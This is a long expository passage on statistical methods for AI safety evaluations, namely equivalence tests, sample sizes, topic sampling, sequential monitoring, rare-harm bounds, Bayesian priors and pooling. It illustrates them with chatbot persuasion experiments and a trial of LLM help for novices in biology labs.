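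To help readers who disagree with the registered margin, researchers can also report the smallest margin that the data support, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their ±2.1 points for the label. For a one-sided test, this is the upper bound. A reader who would accept a change of up to 2.5 points can conclude that the label's effect is small enough, but one who would accept only a tenth of the chatbot's influence, about 1.3 points, cannot tell whether it is.

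## How many participants, topics and settings are needed

Even if an AI label has no effect, the label experiment would have needed about 3,900 people per group, instead of about 500, to have a good chance of ruling out a one-tenth change in the chatbot's influence. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how many participants they need and when adding more will stop helping, for instance because the chatbot argues about too few topics.

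### From a margin to a sample size

To plan a study, researchers fix the error rate (5% here), the power they want (80%) and the margin Δ, and they assume a value for the true effect. Take a one-sided test and a true effect of zero. The test passes when the estimate is below Δ − 1.645 standard errors. If the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates fall below 0.842 standard errors, so the study has 80% power when

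Δ − 1.645 × standard error = 0.842 × standard error.

With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 12.4 σ²/Δ².

An equivalence test can fail on either side. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, each side may fail only 10% of the time, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 17.1 σ²/Δ².

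Lakens gives this second formula with the margin in standard deviations. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations, for example, requires 1,713 people per group.

The table uses a σ of about 19.5 points, a realistic value based on the label experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr obtained a standard error of 1.23 points with groups of 509 and 494, which implies a σ of that size after adjustment for people's first ratings.

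| Margin (points) | One-sided test, people per group | Equivalence test, people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 345 | 475 |
| 3 | 520 | 725 |
| 2 | 1,180 | 1,630 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 18,800 | 26,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample. With a margin of half a point, an equivalence test needs 52,000 people in its two groups, which is more than the 29,560 participants in the largest of the three UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues.

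For yes-or-no outcomes, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who act. In Google DeepMind's health studies, about 10% of the people who saw the cards gave up bonus money for a supplement. A one-sided test would need about 10,800 people per group to rule out an increase of 1 percentage point, but Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,050.

### What the first rating saves

The figures in the table would be much higher if researchers ignored what people thought before the conversation. In the label experiment, ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 27.1 points. At that spread, an equivalence test with a 1-point margin would need about 12,600 people per group instead of 6,500.

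Nearly all of the reduction in required sample size comes from adjusting for the first rating. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in one of their power calculations that first ratings would explain 45% of the variance in second ratings, and their published results imply about 44%.

The ratings varied more than in their pilot, so with the standard error they obtained, the equivalence test had about 83% power instead of the planned 89.4%. A researcher who relies on a small pilot should therefore plan with a σ somewhat above the pilot's.

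Researchers can't take a baseline rating of an act such as signing a petition, so they have to adjust for related measures instead. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real UK petitions. The analysis adjusted for earlier support for the petition, support for the organisation behind it and interest in charities. Such measures usually predict the outcome less well than an earlier measurement of the same thing, so adjusting for them reduces the number of participants needed by less.

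The sample sizes from the formulas also include only people who finish. In the label experiment, between 6% and 8% of each group dropped out after reaching the page with the policy. The strictest data-quality check then removed 127 of the 1,500 who remained.

### If the true effect is above zero

All of these sample sizes assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If it is some other value δ below the margin, the estimates scatter around δ, and the study has to distinguish δ from Δ. The one-sided formula becomes

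n = 12.4 σ²/(Δ − δ)².

When the true effect is half the margin, Δ − δ is half of Δ, so the required sample is four times as large. For a margin of 1 point, it rises from 4,700 to 18,800 per group. The equivalence test then needs the same number, because a system with a true effect that far above zero almost always passes the lower test.

If a developer plans for a zero effect but the true effect is half the margin, the study will usually be inconclusive even though the system is acceptable. Its chance of passing falls from 80% to 34%. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* warns against assuming zero when there is good reason to expect a small effect. In its example, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 standard deviations and 90% power needs 88 participants per group if the true effect is zero and 109 if it is 0.1.

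Assuming a true effect of zero is reasonable for some comparisons, such as a chatbot with and without a label or a new version against an old one, but not for a chatbot's whole effect on opinion. The average effect in the UK studies was 9.4 points. A system that persuasive can't reliably pass a test with a 3-point margin at any sample size, and recruiting more people would make it more likely to fail.

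### Too few topics

A chatbot may be much better at changing minds about rail fares than about immigration. If an experiment covers only rail fares, its confidence interval applies only to that topic. Most safety claims are broader, so the researchers also need to allow for the chance that they picked unusual topics.

Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose treating topics much as researchers treat people. They draw topics at random from a defined list, run the same experiment on each and combine the results to estimate the average effect across the list. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects between topics. If a study spreads n people per group evenly over K topics, then

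standard error = √(2σ²/n + τ²/K).

Recruiting more people shrinks the first term only. However many take part, the standard error cannot fall below τ/√K.

None of the persuasion studies discussed so far estimates τ directly. The 60 issues in the label experiment had shown effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points in the UK studies, which suggests a wide spread. Part of that range is noise, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked issues with high effects and the original estimates rest on roughly a hundred people per issue. For illustration, the next table assumes τ = 3 points and shows how far the 95% upper bound lies above the estimate when the number of participants is unlimited.

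| Topics | Distance if τ is known (points) | Distance if the study has to estimate τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | Impossible to estimate |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 700 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With three topics, the bound would be 2.8 points above the estimate even if the study included the whole population. Researchers also don't know τ, and three topics give a very poor estimate of it. They usually allow for this by replacing 1.645 with 2.92, which puts the bound 5.1 points above the estimate. With 60 topics, this adjustment makes almost no difference.

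Adding participants can make a claim more misleading when a study covers only one topic. Suppose researchers choose a topic at random, calculate a 95% upper bound in the ordinary way and present it as a bound on the average topic. The bound lies above the true average 87% of the time with 100 people per group, but only 56% of the time with 10,000. More participants narrow the interval around the chosen topic's effect, but they don't reduce the difference between that effect and the average across topics.

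Several published experiments cover few topics. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two issues, on which the chatbots had effects of 20.3 and 13.6 percentage points. If we treated the two as a random sample of issues, the average effect would be 17 points and the 95% upper bound about 38, even with 12,988 participants. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues used three policies in each country, and people in the finance studies all faced a similar choice between a safe fund and a risky one. The upper bound of 5.4 percentage points on requests for financial advice therefore applies to that choice, and the effect might be larger or smaller for mortgages or pensions.

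Adding topics is usually cheaper than adding people, because the same model can generate arguments on any topic. With a margin of 1 point, a true average of zero and τ = 3, a one-sided test can't reach 80% power with fewer than 56 topics. It needs about 65,000 people per group with 60 topics, 8,800 with 120 topics and 5,100 with 700 topics. If the effect were the same for every topic, it would need 4,700.

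### Where the topics come from

Hackenburg and colleagues used only ten issues in their first round of conversations and then built a longer list. They collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people, which left 384. They also chose 15 policy areas and had GPT-4o write six sub-topics for each area and four stances for each sub-topic, half of them liberal and half conservative. After a manual check, 697 stances remained.

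The list determines which topics the average effect covers. A bound based on these stances covers a broad range of policy questions but not attacks on a named politician, because the team excluded individual people. A developer who writes its own list can fill it with topics on which nobody changes their mind. To prevent this, someone should fix the list and the sampling method before the experiment, for the same reason that researchers fix the margin in advance.

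Choosing topics deliberately is sometimes justified. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wanted to know whether a label weakens persuasion on issues where persuasion occurs, and they state that their estimate applies to such issues. Someone who wants a cautious upper bound on a chatbot's influence could also choose topics on which people are easier to persuade, because the bound would then probably be too high for the average topic.

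The label experiment and the petition studies both used a random intercept for each issue, which lets the level of support differ between issues but not the effect of the label or the chatbot. τ measures how much that effect varies between issues. In the label experiment, the intercepts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, but we can't infer from this how much the label's effect varied.

This makes little difference with 60 issues. If the label's effect varied across issues with τ = 3, its 90% interval would widen only from [−1.97, 2.08] to about [−2.1, 2.2]. With three issues, the interval would be about [−3.4, 3.6] even if the researchers knew τ, and the test would barely have passed with its margin of 3.7. If they had to estimate τ from the three issues, the test would have failed.

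*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also reports results with each issue left out in turn. This is a good way to check whether one petition produced most of the effect. But it covers only the topics in the study, so it doesn't replace an allowance for how the effect might differ on other topics.

Even with a sound bound on the average effect across topics, the effect on the worst topic could be much larger. If the average effect is zero and τ is 3 points, one topic in twenty has an effect above 4.9 points. Testing topics separately would require a full sample for each. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that the estimated effect of disclosing the chatbot's intent was negative on all 60 issues, but each issue had only about eight people per group. With so few people, a raw estimate has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the researchers used a method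 that pulls each estimate towards the overall average of almost −7. The result is good evidence that disclosure has a negative effect on average, but only weak evidence about any particular issue.

### When every setting must pass

A developer may want to claim that its chatbot's effect is below the margin in each of several settings, such as the nine combinations of subject and country in the Google DeepMind studies. The developer should make this claim only if the test for every setting passes. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. An equivalence test combines its two one-sided tests in the same way.

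The developer doesn't need to correct the 5% error rate for the number of tests. Suppose the chatbot is too persuasive in India and harmless everywhere else. The developer will make a false claim only if the chatbot passes the Indian test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other eight tests can't raise that rate, because failing any of them also blocks the claim. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, likewise requires no correction when a drug must succeed on every one of several outcomes, because there is only one way to succeed.

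Power suffers instead. If each of nine independent tests has 80% power, the chance that all nine pass is 0.8⁹, or 13%. A developer with a harmless chatbot would therefore fail to get its certificate about seven times out of eight. For two outcomes, the FDA calculates a joint power of 64% and suggests raising the power of each test to about 90%. With nine settings, each test needs 97.6% power to give the whole set 80%, and the one-sided formula becomes

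n ≈ 26.1 σ²/Δ²,

or 2.1 times as many people in every setting.

The Google DeepMind studies had about 370 people per group in each setting. For an outcome that 10% of people show, a one-sided test with groups of that size has 80% power only if the margin is at least 5.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of passing in all nine settings, the margin would have to be 7.9 points, almost as large as the 10% rate.

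Each of the nine tests needs a 5% threshold to keep the error rate of the whole claim at 5%. A much looser threshold would be enough if the chatbot's effect were exactly at the margin in all nine settings, because the chance of all nine tests passing by mistake would be very small. But the developer doesn't know that this is the case. If the effect is at the margin only in India and far below it elsewhere, the other eight tests will almost certainly pass, so the chance of wrongly passing all nine is about the threshold used for India. The FDA rejects a similar proposal for drug trials, which is to test each outcome at 6% or 7% to recover lost power. It also advises against requiring more than two outcomes unless there is a strong medical reason.

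A developer could instead pool the settings and bound the average effect, which requires far fewer participants but can hide a large effect in one country.

Another option is to test the settings in an order fixed in advance, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The developer may then claim a pass for every setting before the failure, and the chance of any false claim stays at 5%. But a failure in the second setting prevents any claim about the remaining seven. A developer might also put the easiest settings first, so regulators should have a say in the order.

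Without such an order, a developer that tests nine settings and lists the ones that pass needs a correction. If all nine effects are at the margin, the chance that at least one passes by mistake is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Bonferroni correction brings that chance below 5% by testing each setting at the 0.56% level.

### Testing until something passes

The error rate rises in the same way if a developer can repeat the experiment with new participants until it passes. If the chatbot's effect is exactly at the margin, each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, so the chance of at least one rises to 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. In drug trials, each test usually has a 2.5% chance of a false success, and the FDA puts the overall chance at about 22% when there are ten independent outcomes and success on any one would count.

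Testing many versions of a chatbot creates the same problem. A developer might train twenty versions, test them all and release the one with the lowest estimate. That version may really be less persuasive, which is a good reason to choose it, but its estimate is also likely to be too low because of which participants happened to be assigned to it. If all twenty were equally persuasive, the lowest estimate would on average be 1.9 standard errors below the true effect, or 2.3 points with the label experiment's standard error of 1.23 points.

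The best remedy is to use the first round of tests only to choose a version, and then to test that version once on new people. The second test has an ordinary 5% error rate because the choice did not depend on its data. If the developer can't afford a second test, it can divide the error rate by the number of versions. With twenty versions, each has to pass at 0.25%, so the upper bound lies 2.81 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645. Either way, readers need to know how many tests the developer ran, including the failed ones.

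Repeatedly testing the same growing sample raises the chance of a false pass less than starting again each time, because each test reuses earlier data, but the chance still grows with every test. If researchers test ten times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the ordinary one-sided test passes, the chance of a false pass is about 17%. If they keep adding data and testing indefinitely, a system exactly at the margin will eventually pass.

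Researchers who know how many times they will look at the data can raise the threshold to compensate. For example, with five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 2.12 standard errors at each look keeps the total error rate near 5%. They can then stop early if the system is clearly harmless, but they need a larger sample if it isn't.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

A company that monitors a deployed chatbot may not know when it will stop collecting data. For example, it could give a random tenth of its users a version with a new safeguard and compare their answers with everyone else's each week. The company needs a *confidence sequence* for this, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967.

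An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true effect. The company can therefore check the results after every conversation, stop whenever it likes and use the latest interval. Even if it stops because the upper limit has just dropped below the margin, it can still validly claim that the effect is smaller than the margin.

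One common version for large samples has limits at

estimate ± standard error × √[(1 + m/n) × ln((1 + n/m)/0.0025)],

where n is the number of people per group so far, ln is the natural logarithm and m is a number the company fixes in advance. The number m determines when the interval is most efficient, which is at about eight or nine times m. The next table uses m = 1,000 and a spread of 19.5 points.

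| People per group so far | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.7 | ±3.2 |
| 8,000 | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |
| 100,000 | ±0.17 | ±0.29 |

Even at its most efficient, the confidence sequence extends about 3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval, so the company needs about 2.4 times as many people to make it as narrow. The larger sample is expensive in an experiment with paid participants, but it may be acceptable for a chatbot with millions of users.

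A confidence sequence protects only against the error that comes from checking the results repeatedly, not against changes to the chatbot during the study. If a company updates the model in March, the data from January and February come from a different system. The company has to start a new sequence or settle for a claim about the average of the two versions.

### Rare and severe outcomes

Some harms are too rare to noticeably change an average. A chatbot might persuade one user in 10,000 to stop taking essential medicine or hand over their life savings, and have no effect on the others. Developers can count such cases instead of averaging ratings.

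Suppose researchers follow n people who used the chatbot and none of them suffers the harm. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, gave the previous section's bound of 0.3% for 1,000 conversations without manipulation. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers need to observe no cases among about 30,000 people.

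Researchers who observe one or two cases can still make the same claim, but they need a larger sample. The upper bound becomes 4.7/n after one case and 6.3/n after two, so they would need about 47,000 or 63,000 people. They should decide in advance how many people to follow, because adding more whenever a case occurs is another form of testing until a test passes.

As with averages, a system whose true rate is a little below the limit will probably fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of finding no cases among 30,000 people is 22%. For an 80% chance of finding none, the true rate has to be below about 1 in 134,000.

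The bound depends on the number of independent cases, which can be much smaller than the number of conversations. If 3,000 people each have ten conversations with the chatbot, the 30,000 conversations are not independent, because someone who resists the chatbot once will often resist it again. With a correlation of 0.3 between one person's conversations, they provide only about as much information as 8,100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,700. Conversations with thousands of near-identical simulated users are not independent either.

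The rule of three also has no comparison group, so it bounds how often the harm happens to chatbot users, whatever the cause. This works well if the harm almost never happens otherwise, or if the cause is obvious from a transcript. It fails for harms that are already fairly common. Suppose one person in 1,000 loses their savings to a bad investment each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 30,000 users, researchers would expect about 30 such losses a year even if the chatbot were harmless. To show that the chatbot adds less than 1 case per 10,000 people, they would have to compare users with non-users, and the one-sided formula gives about 1.2 million people per group.

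## Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

The 95% in a 95% upper confidence bound describes the procedure, not the particular chatbot being tested. A regulator who reads that a chatbot's bound is 2.8 points will probably still conclude that its effect is below 2.8 points with 95% probability. To give that kind of probability, researchers need a Bayesian analysis. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the effect that reflects what they believed before the study, and combine it with the data to get a *posterior*, which reflects what they should believe afterwards. The posterior gives the probability that the effect is below the margin Δ. It also gives the 95% upper *credible bound*, the value below which the effect lies with 95% probability.

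These probabilities are what most readers want, but they depend on the prior. A developer who is free to choose the prior can make almost any system look safe.

### Combining a prior with an estimate

The arithmetic is simple when the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the study produces an estimate y with standard error e. The posterior is then also normal, with

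variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²)

mean = variance × (m/s² + y/e²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate. A vague prior (large s) gets little weight, and so does an imprecise study (large e).

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label changed a chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. Suppose a reader expected the label to do little and had a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The posterior variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/1.51) = 1.10, so the posterior standard deviation is 1.05, and the posterior mean is 0.04. The 95% upper credible bound is

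0.04 + 1.645 × 1.05 = 1.77 points.

The table repeats the calculation for other priors. A flat prior treats every effect size as equally likely. The prior centred on 3.7, the registered margin, suits a reader who suspects that an official badge makes the chatbot more credible and thinks the effect is equally likely to be above or below that margin.

| Prior for the label's effect | 95% upper bound before the experiment | 95% upper bound afterwards | Probability that the effect is within ±3.7 |
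|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 2.08 | 99.7% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 2 | 3.29 | 1.77 | 99.96% |
| Centred on 3.7, standard deviation 2 | 6.99 | 2.78 | 99.4% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Over 99.99% |

In this case, the credible bound under a flat prior equals the 95% upper confidence bound, so anyone willing to start from that prior can say there is a 95% probability that the effect is below the bound. Taken literally, a flat prior is absurd because it makes an effect of 80 points as likely as an effect of 1 point, but with about 500 people per group, the data outweigh it.

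The claim that the effect is within ±3.7 points depends little on the prior. Even the suspicious reader ends up more than 99% sure of it, and a reader whose prior has a standard deviation of 2 would have to start out expecting an effect of about 7 points before the upper bound reached 3.7. An upper bound of 2 points depends more on the prior, because only the priors centred on zero support it.

### How a prior can manufacture safety

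In the last row of the table, the prior almost entirely determines the upper bound. The prior's own 95% upper bound is 0.82 points, so with a margin of 1 point the system passes before any data are collected. The experiment then lowers the bound by only 0.05 points.

Even a large estimated effect would hardly have changed the conclusion. If the estimate had been 5 points, more than four standard errors above zero, the upper bound would have been 1.5 points. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 has the same influence as an earlier experiment that found an effect of exactly zero with a standard error of 0.5. Given the spread of ratings in the label experiment, such an experiment would need about 3,000 people per group, six times the roughly 500 per group in the label experiment itself.

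If the true effect is 5 points, the margin is 2 points and the standard error is 1.23, a developer with this prior would falsely pass in 99.9% of experiments, because the upper bound would be below 2 points.

Such a prior also brings back the incentive to run weak studies. The first section's hypothetical study, with 100 people per group, had an upper confidence bound of 5.7 points. With the narrow prior, its upper credible bound is 0.84 points, because the sample is too small to outweigh the prior.

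More reasonable priors also raise the rate of false passes. If the true effect is 3.7 points, an upper confidence bound falls below 3.7 in 5% of experiments. A credible bound based on a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 falls below it in 21%. A Bayesian can reply that effects as large as 3.7 are rare under this prior, and that the credible bound is right 95% of the time when averaged over the prior. This reply is correct if the prior matches the effects of the systems that developers actually test. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does, and the developer benefits if they believe it.

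With a flat prior, Bayesian methods also don't prevent the extra false passes that come from repeated looks at the data. The rule "stop when the probability of an effect below Δ exceeds 95%" is then the same as "stop when the one-sided test passes", so it produces false passes just as often. This is true even though the posterior doesn't depend on when the researchers planned to stop, which is why people sometimes recommend Bayesian methods.

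### Sceptical priors and earlier models

In drug trials, researchers often use a *sceptical prior* centred on zero, so that only strong data can establish a benefit. In a safety test, the same prior is optimistic, because zero is the result the developer hopes for. A sceptical prior for a safety claim gives substantial probability to harmful effects, as the prior centred on the margin does. A system that passes with this prior has better evidence in its favour than one that passes only with a prior centred on zero.

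A prior can also come from tests of earlier models, which seems more objective. Suppose a developer measured the effect of its previous chatbot at 1 point, with a standard error of 0.5. It then tests the new chatbot in a smaller experiment and estimates an effect of 4 points, with a standard error of 2. The margin is 3 points.

On its own, the new experiment gives an upper bound of 7.3 points. If the developer uses the old result as its prior, the bound falls to 2.0 points and the new chatbot passes, even though the new experiment's estimate is above the margin. This calculation assumes that the two chatbots have exactly the same effect, which is a large part of what the developer was supposed to test.

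The obvious objection is that a new model may not resemble the old one. The developer can allow for this by adding the variance of the changes between versions to the prior:

prior variance = (standard error of the old result)² + (standard deviation of changes between versions)².

In the UK studies, two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. If changes of that size are typical, the prior variance is 0.5² + 3.5² = 12.5 and the upper bound rises to 6.1 points. The old result then has little influence, which is appropriate when models change this much between versions. However, one observed difference is not enough to estimate the typical change well. If newer models tend to be more persuasive, the centre of the prior should also move up. Earlier results should get more weight when the change is minor, such as a new interface for the same model.

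*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends checking whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to an informed prior. Developers should register the main prior before collecting data, for the same reason they register the margin. They should also report the bound under a flat prior and a sceptical one.

### The region of practical equivalence

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a Bayesian counterpart of the equivalence test. Researchers choose a *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE), the range of effects they consider negligible, such as −3.7 to +3.7 points. They calculate the *highest density interval*, the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the interval lies entirely inside the region, they accept that the effect is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, they conclude that the effect is not negligible. Otherwise, they remain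 undecided.

With a flat prior and intervals of the same width, this rule and an equivalence test give identical results. In practice the widths usually differ, because Kruschke uses a 95% interval and a 5% equivalence test uses a 90% one. For the label experiment, a flat prior gives a 95% interval from −2.35 to 2.47, so the rule supports a margin of 2.47 points, compared with 2.08 for the equivalence test.

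*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* criticises the choice of 95% as arbitrary, since it doesn't follow from a desired error rate or any other principle. The chapter cites another Bayesian textbook that suggests 67%, 89% and 97% because they are prime numbers and easy to remember. It gives two principled options: calculate how often the chosen rule makes false claims, or make no claim and publish the whole posterior. Only the first is enough for regulation, because a regulator has to approve or reject a system. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) notes that Kruschke's rule also gives the best decision under one specific set of losses. A regulator relying on that result would have to agree that those losses fit the case.

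Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, suggest reporting the probability that the effect is inside the region and accepting equivalence if it exceeds 95%. This probability distinguishes an "undecided" result whose interval extends slightly beyond the region from one whose interval is split evenly across the boundary. If the 90% confidence interval in an equivalence test only just fits between −Δ and +Δ, a flat prior leaves 5% of the posterior probability beyond each end, so the probability that the effect is negligible is 90%, not 95%. With the same prior, when a one-sided test only just passes, the probability that the effect is below Δ is 95%.

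### Why evidence for zero is not evidence for "below Δ"

Many Bayesian researchers prefer to report a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely under the first hypothesis. The hypothesis that there is some effect covers many possible sizes, so researchers have to average the probability of the data over a prior for the size.

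The most common version compares a point null, "the effect is exactly zero", with an alternative. If the alternative's prior is centred on zero with standard deviation s, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

√(1 + s²/e²) × exp( −(y²/2e²) × s²/(s² + e²) ).

An interval null, "the effect is within ±Δ", asks a question closer to safety. Liao and colleagues show that its Bayes factor can be calculated from probabilities that any Bayesian analysis provides:

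Bayes factor = posterior odds of being within ±Δ / prior odds of being within ±Δ.

The table gives both for the label experiment, with Δ = 3.7. For the interval null, s is the standard deviation of a single zero-centred prior over all effect sizes.

| s (points) | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Bayes factor for within ±3.7 | Posterior probability of being within ±3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 160 | 99.96% |
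| 5 | 4.2 | 430 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

The experiment provides strong evidence that the effect is within ±3.7 points but only weak to moderate evidence that it is exactly zero. The evidence for exactly zero is weaker because an effect of 1 point, which is also within ±3.7 points, fits the data almost as well.

The evidence for zero also grows as s increases, although the data stay the same. A wide alternative gives weight to enormous effects that the data contradict, so zero looks better by comparison. A wide enough prior can make the Bayes factor in favour of zero arbitrarily large, which is an instance of Lindley's paradox. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) cites the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior as a reason to prefer the ROPE. The last column of the table supports that preference, since the posterior probability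 hardly changes as s increases. According to Liao and colleagues, widening a single prior also makes a large effect more probable in advance, which offsets the extra support for the null.

A developer could exploit the paradox by choosing a very wide alternative. For the study with 100 people per group, which estimated an effect of 1 point, an alternative with a standard deviation of 20 points gives a Bayes factor of 6.7 in favour of zero, which by common conventions is moderate evidence of no effect. But if the analysis uses the same wide prior without singling out zero, the probability that the effect exceeds 3 points is 24%. No single rule such as "use a wide prior" guards against both the false evidence for zero from a wide alternative and the falsely low bound from a narrow prior around zero.

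The opposite mistake is to treat evidence that an effect isn't zero as evidence that it is dangerous. For the 0.43-point gain from personal information in the UK studies, the Bayes factor with s = 1 is about 300 to 1 against zero, yet the effect easily passes a test with a margin of 1 point.

An interval null still needs a justified margin. Liao and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blocker drugs in heart attack patients, measuring the average effect on deaths as a log odds ratio. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect larger than the margin was 35.6 with a margin of 0.1, 4.4 with a margin of 0.2 and 0.4 with a margin of 0.3. The effect looked clearly important with the smallest margin and probably unimportant with the largest. Their prior widened with the margin, so both contributed to the change.

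Researchers disagree about whether these methods really differ from equivalence tests. A 2021 simulation study by Linde and colleagues recommended Bayes factors because the other methods rarely established equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after adjusting each method to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. The differences almost disappeared, except that the two one-sided tests remained weaker in small samples. To keep that rate at 5%, the Bayes factor had to exceed a threshold of 4.0 to 196.2, depending on the sample size, margin and prior, whereas the original study had used thresholds of 3 and 10. Much of the apparent advantage of Bayes factors therefore came from accepting more false claims.

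Campbell and Gustafson point out that Bayes factors have their own justification, because they minimise the average loss if the true effects follow the prior. They conclude that researchers should choose a method on principle, not because it performs better in simulations. When a developer tests its own product, limiting false passes has a practical advantage, because a regulator can enforce the limit without agreeing with the developer about which effects were likely before the test.

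### Sharing information across topics and countries

An experiment that covers many topics usually has few people on each one. A *hierarchical model* treats the true effects on the different topics as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. In effect, the other topics supply the prior for each topic. If the overall average and the spread between topics, τ, are known, the estimate for a topic is

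w × (the topic's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the overall average), with w = τ²/(τ² + e²).

Topics with little data have a large standard error e and therefore a small w, so the model pulls their estimates most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It usually makes the estimates more accurate as a group, because the most extreme raw estimates tend to be extreme partly by luck.

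The same pull toward the average can hide an issue that really is different. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used partial pooling to estimate that disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by at least 2.0 points on each. The standard error for a single issue is about 9.5 points, so if τ were 5 points (an illustrative value), w would be only 0.22. An issue on which disclosure appeared to increase persuasion by 10 points would then get a pooled estimate of −3.2. The pooled estimate would be positive only if the raw estimate were above +24.

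In safety claims, results from harmless settings can mask a harmful effect in another. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in ten countries, with a standard error of 1.5 points in each. The estimated effect is 0 in nine countries and 6 points in the tenth. The overall average is 0.6 points, and a standard calculation puts the spread between countries at about 1.2 points. The model then reduces the tenth country's estimate from 6 points to 2.6 and its 95% upper bound from 8.5 points to about 4.3. With a margin of 5 points, the chatbot passes in that country even though the original estimate there exceeds the margin.

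If nothing distinguished the tenth country in advance, much of the 6 points is probably luck, and the lower, pooled estimate is the better guess. But if the chatbot's safeguards were trained mainly in English and the tenth country speaks another language, there is reason to expect a different effect there. The model accounts for this only if it includes language. The usual assumption that effects follow a normal distribution worsens the problem because it treats large outliers as very unlikely. Distributions with heavier tails pull outliers toward the average less.

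Researchers can get most of the benefit of pooling with less risk by publishing each setting's estimate next to the pooled one. A pooled bound shouldn't replace the separate tests that a claim about every country requires.

### A null result from a biology laboratory

The choice of statistical model mattered a great deal in a trial from another area of AI risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to produce a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, and the primary outcome was completing the three core tasks.

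Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is null, but the data are compatible with AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

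After seeing the results, they therefore fitted a hierarchical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For the core sequence, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

In a simple Bayesian analysis of the core sequence alone, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance for each group, the nine successes imply a probability of only about 36% that AI helped. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The hierarchical model reaches 78% mainly because it also uses results from the individual tasks. People with AI did better on four of the five, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI.

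Borrowing makes sense if AI helps about equally with each task, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Molecular cloning was the exception, with a ratio of 0.85, and the transcripts suggest this was because the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Pooling pulls the estimate for cloning towards those for tasks where AI did better, although nobody could complete the core sequence without cloning. Hong and colleagues chose the hierarchical model because it predicted left-out data best, but it scored barely better than a similar model with no sharing between tasks (−309.0 against −310.8). The alternative models gave similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

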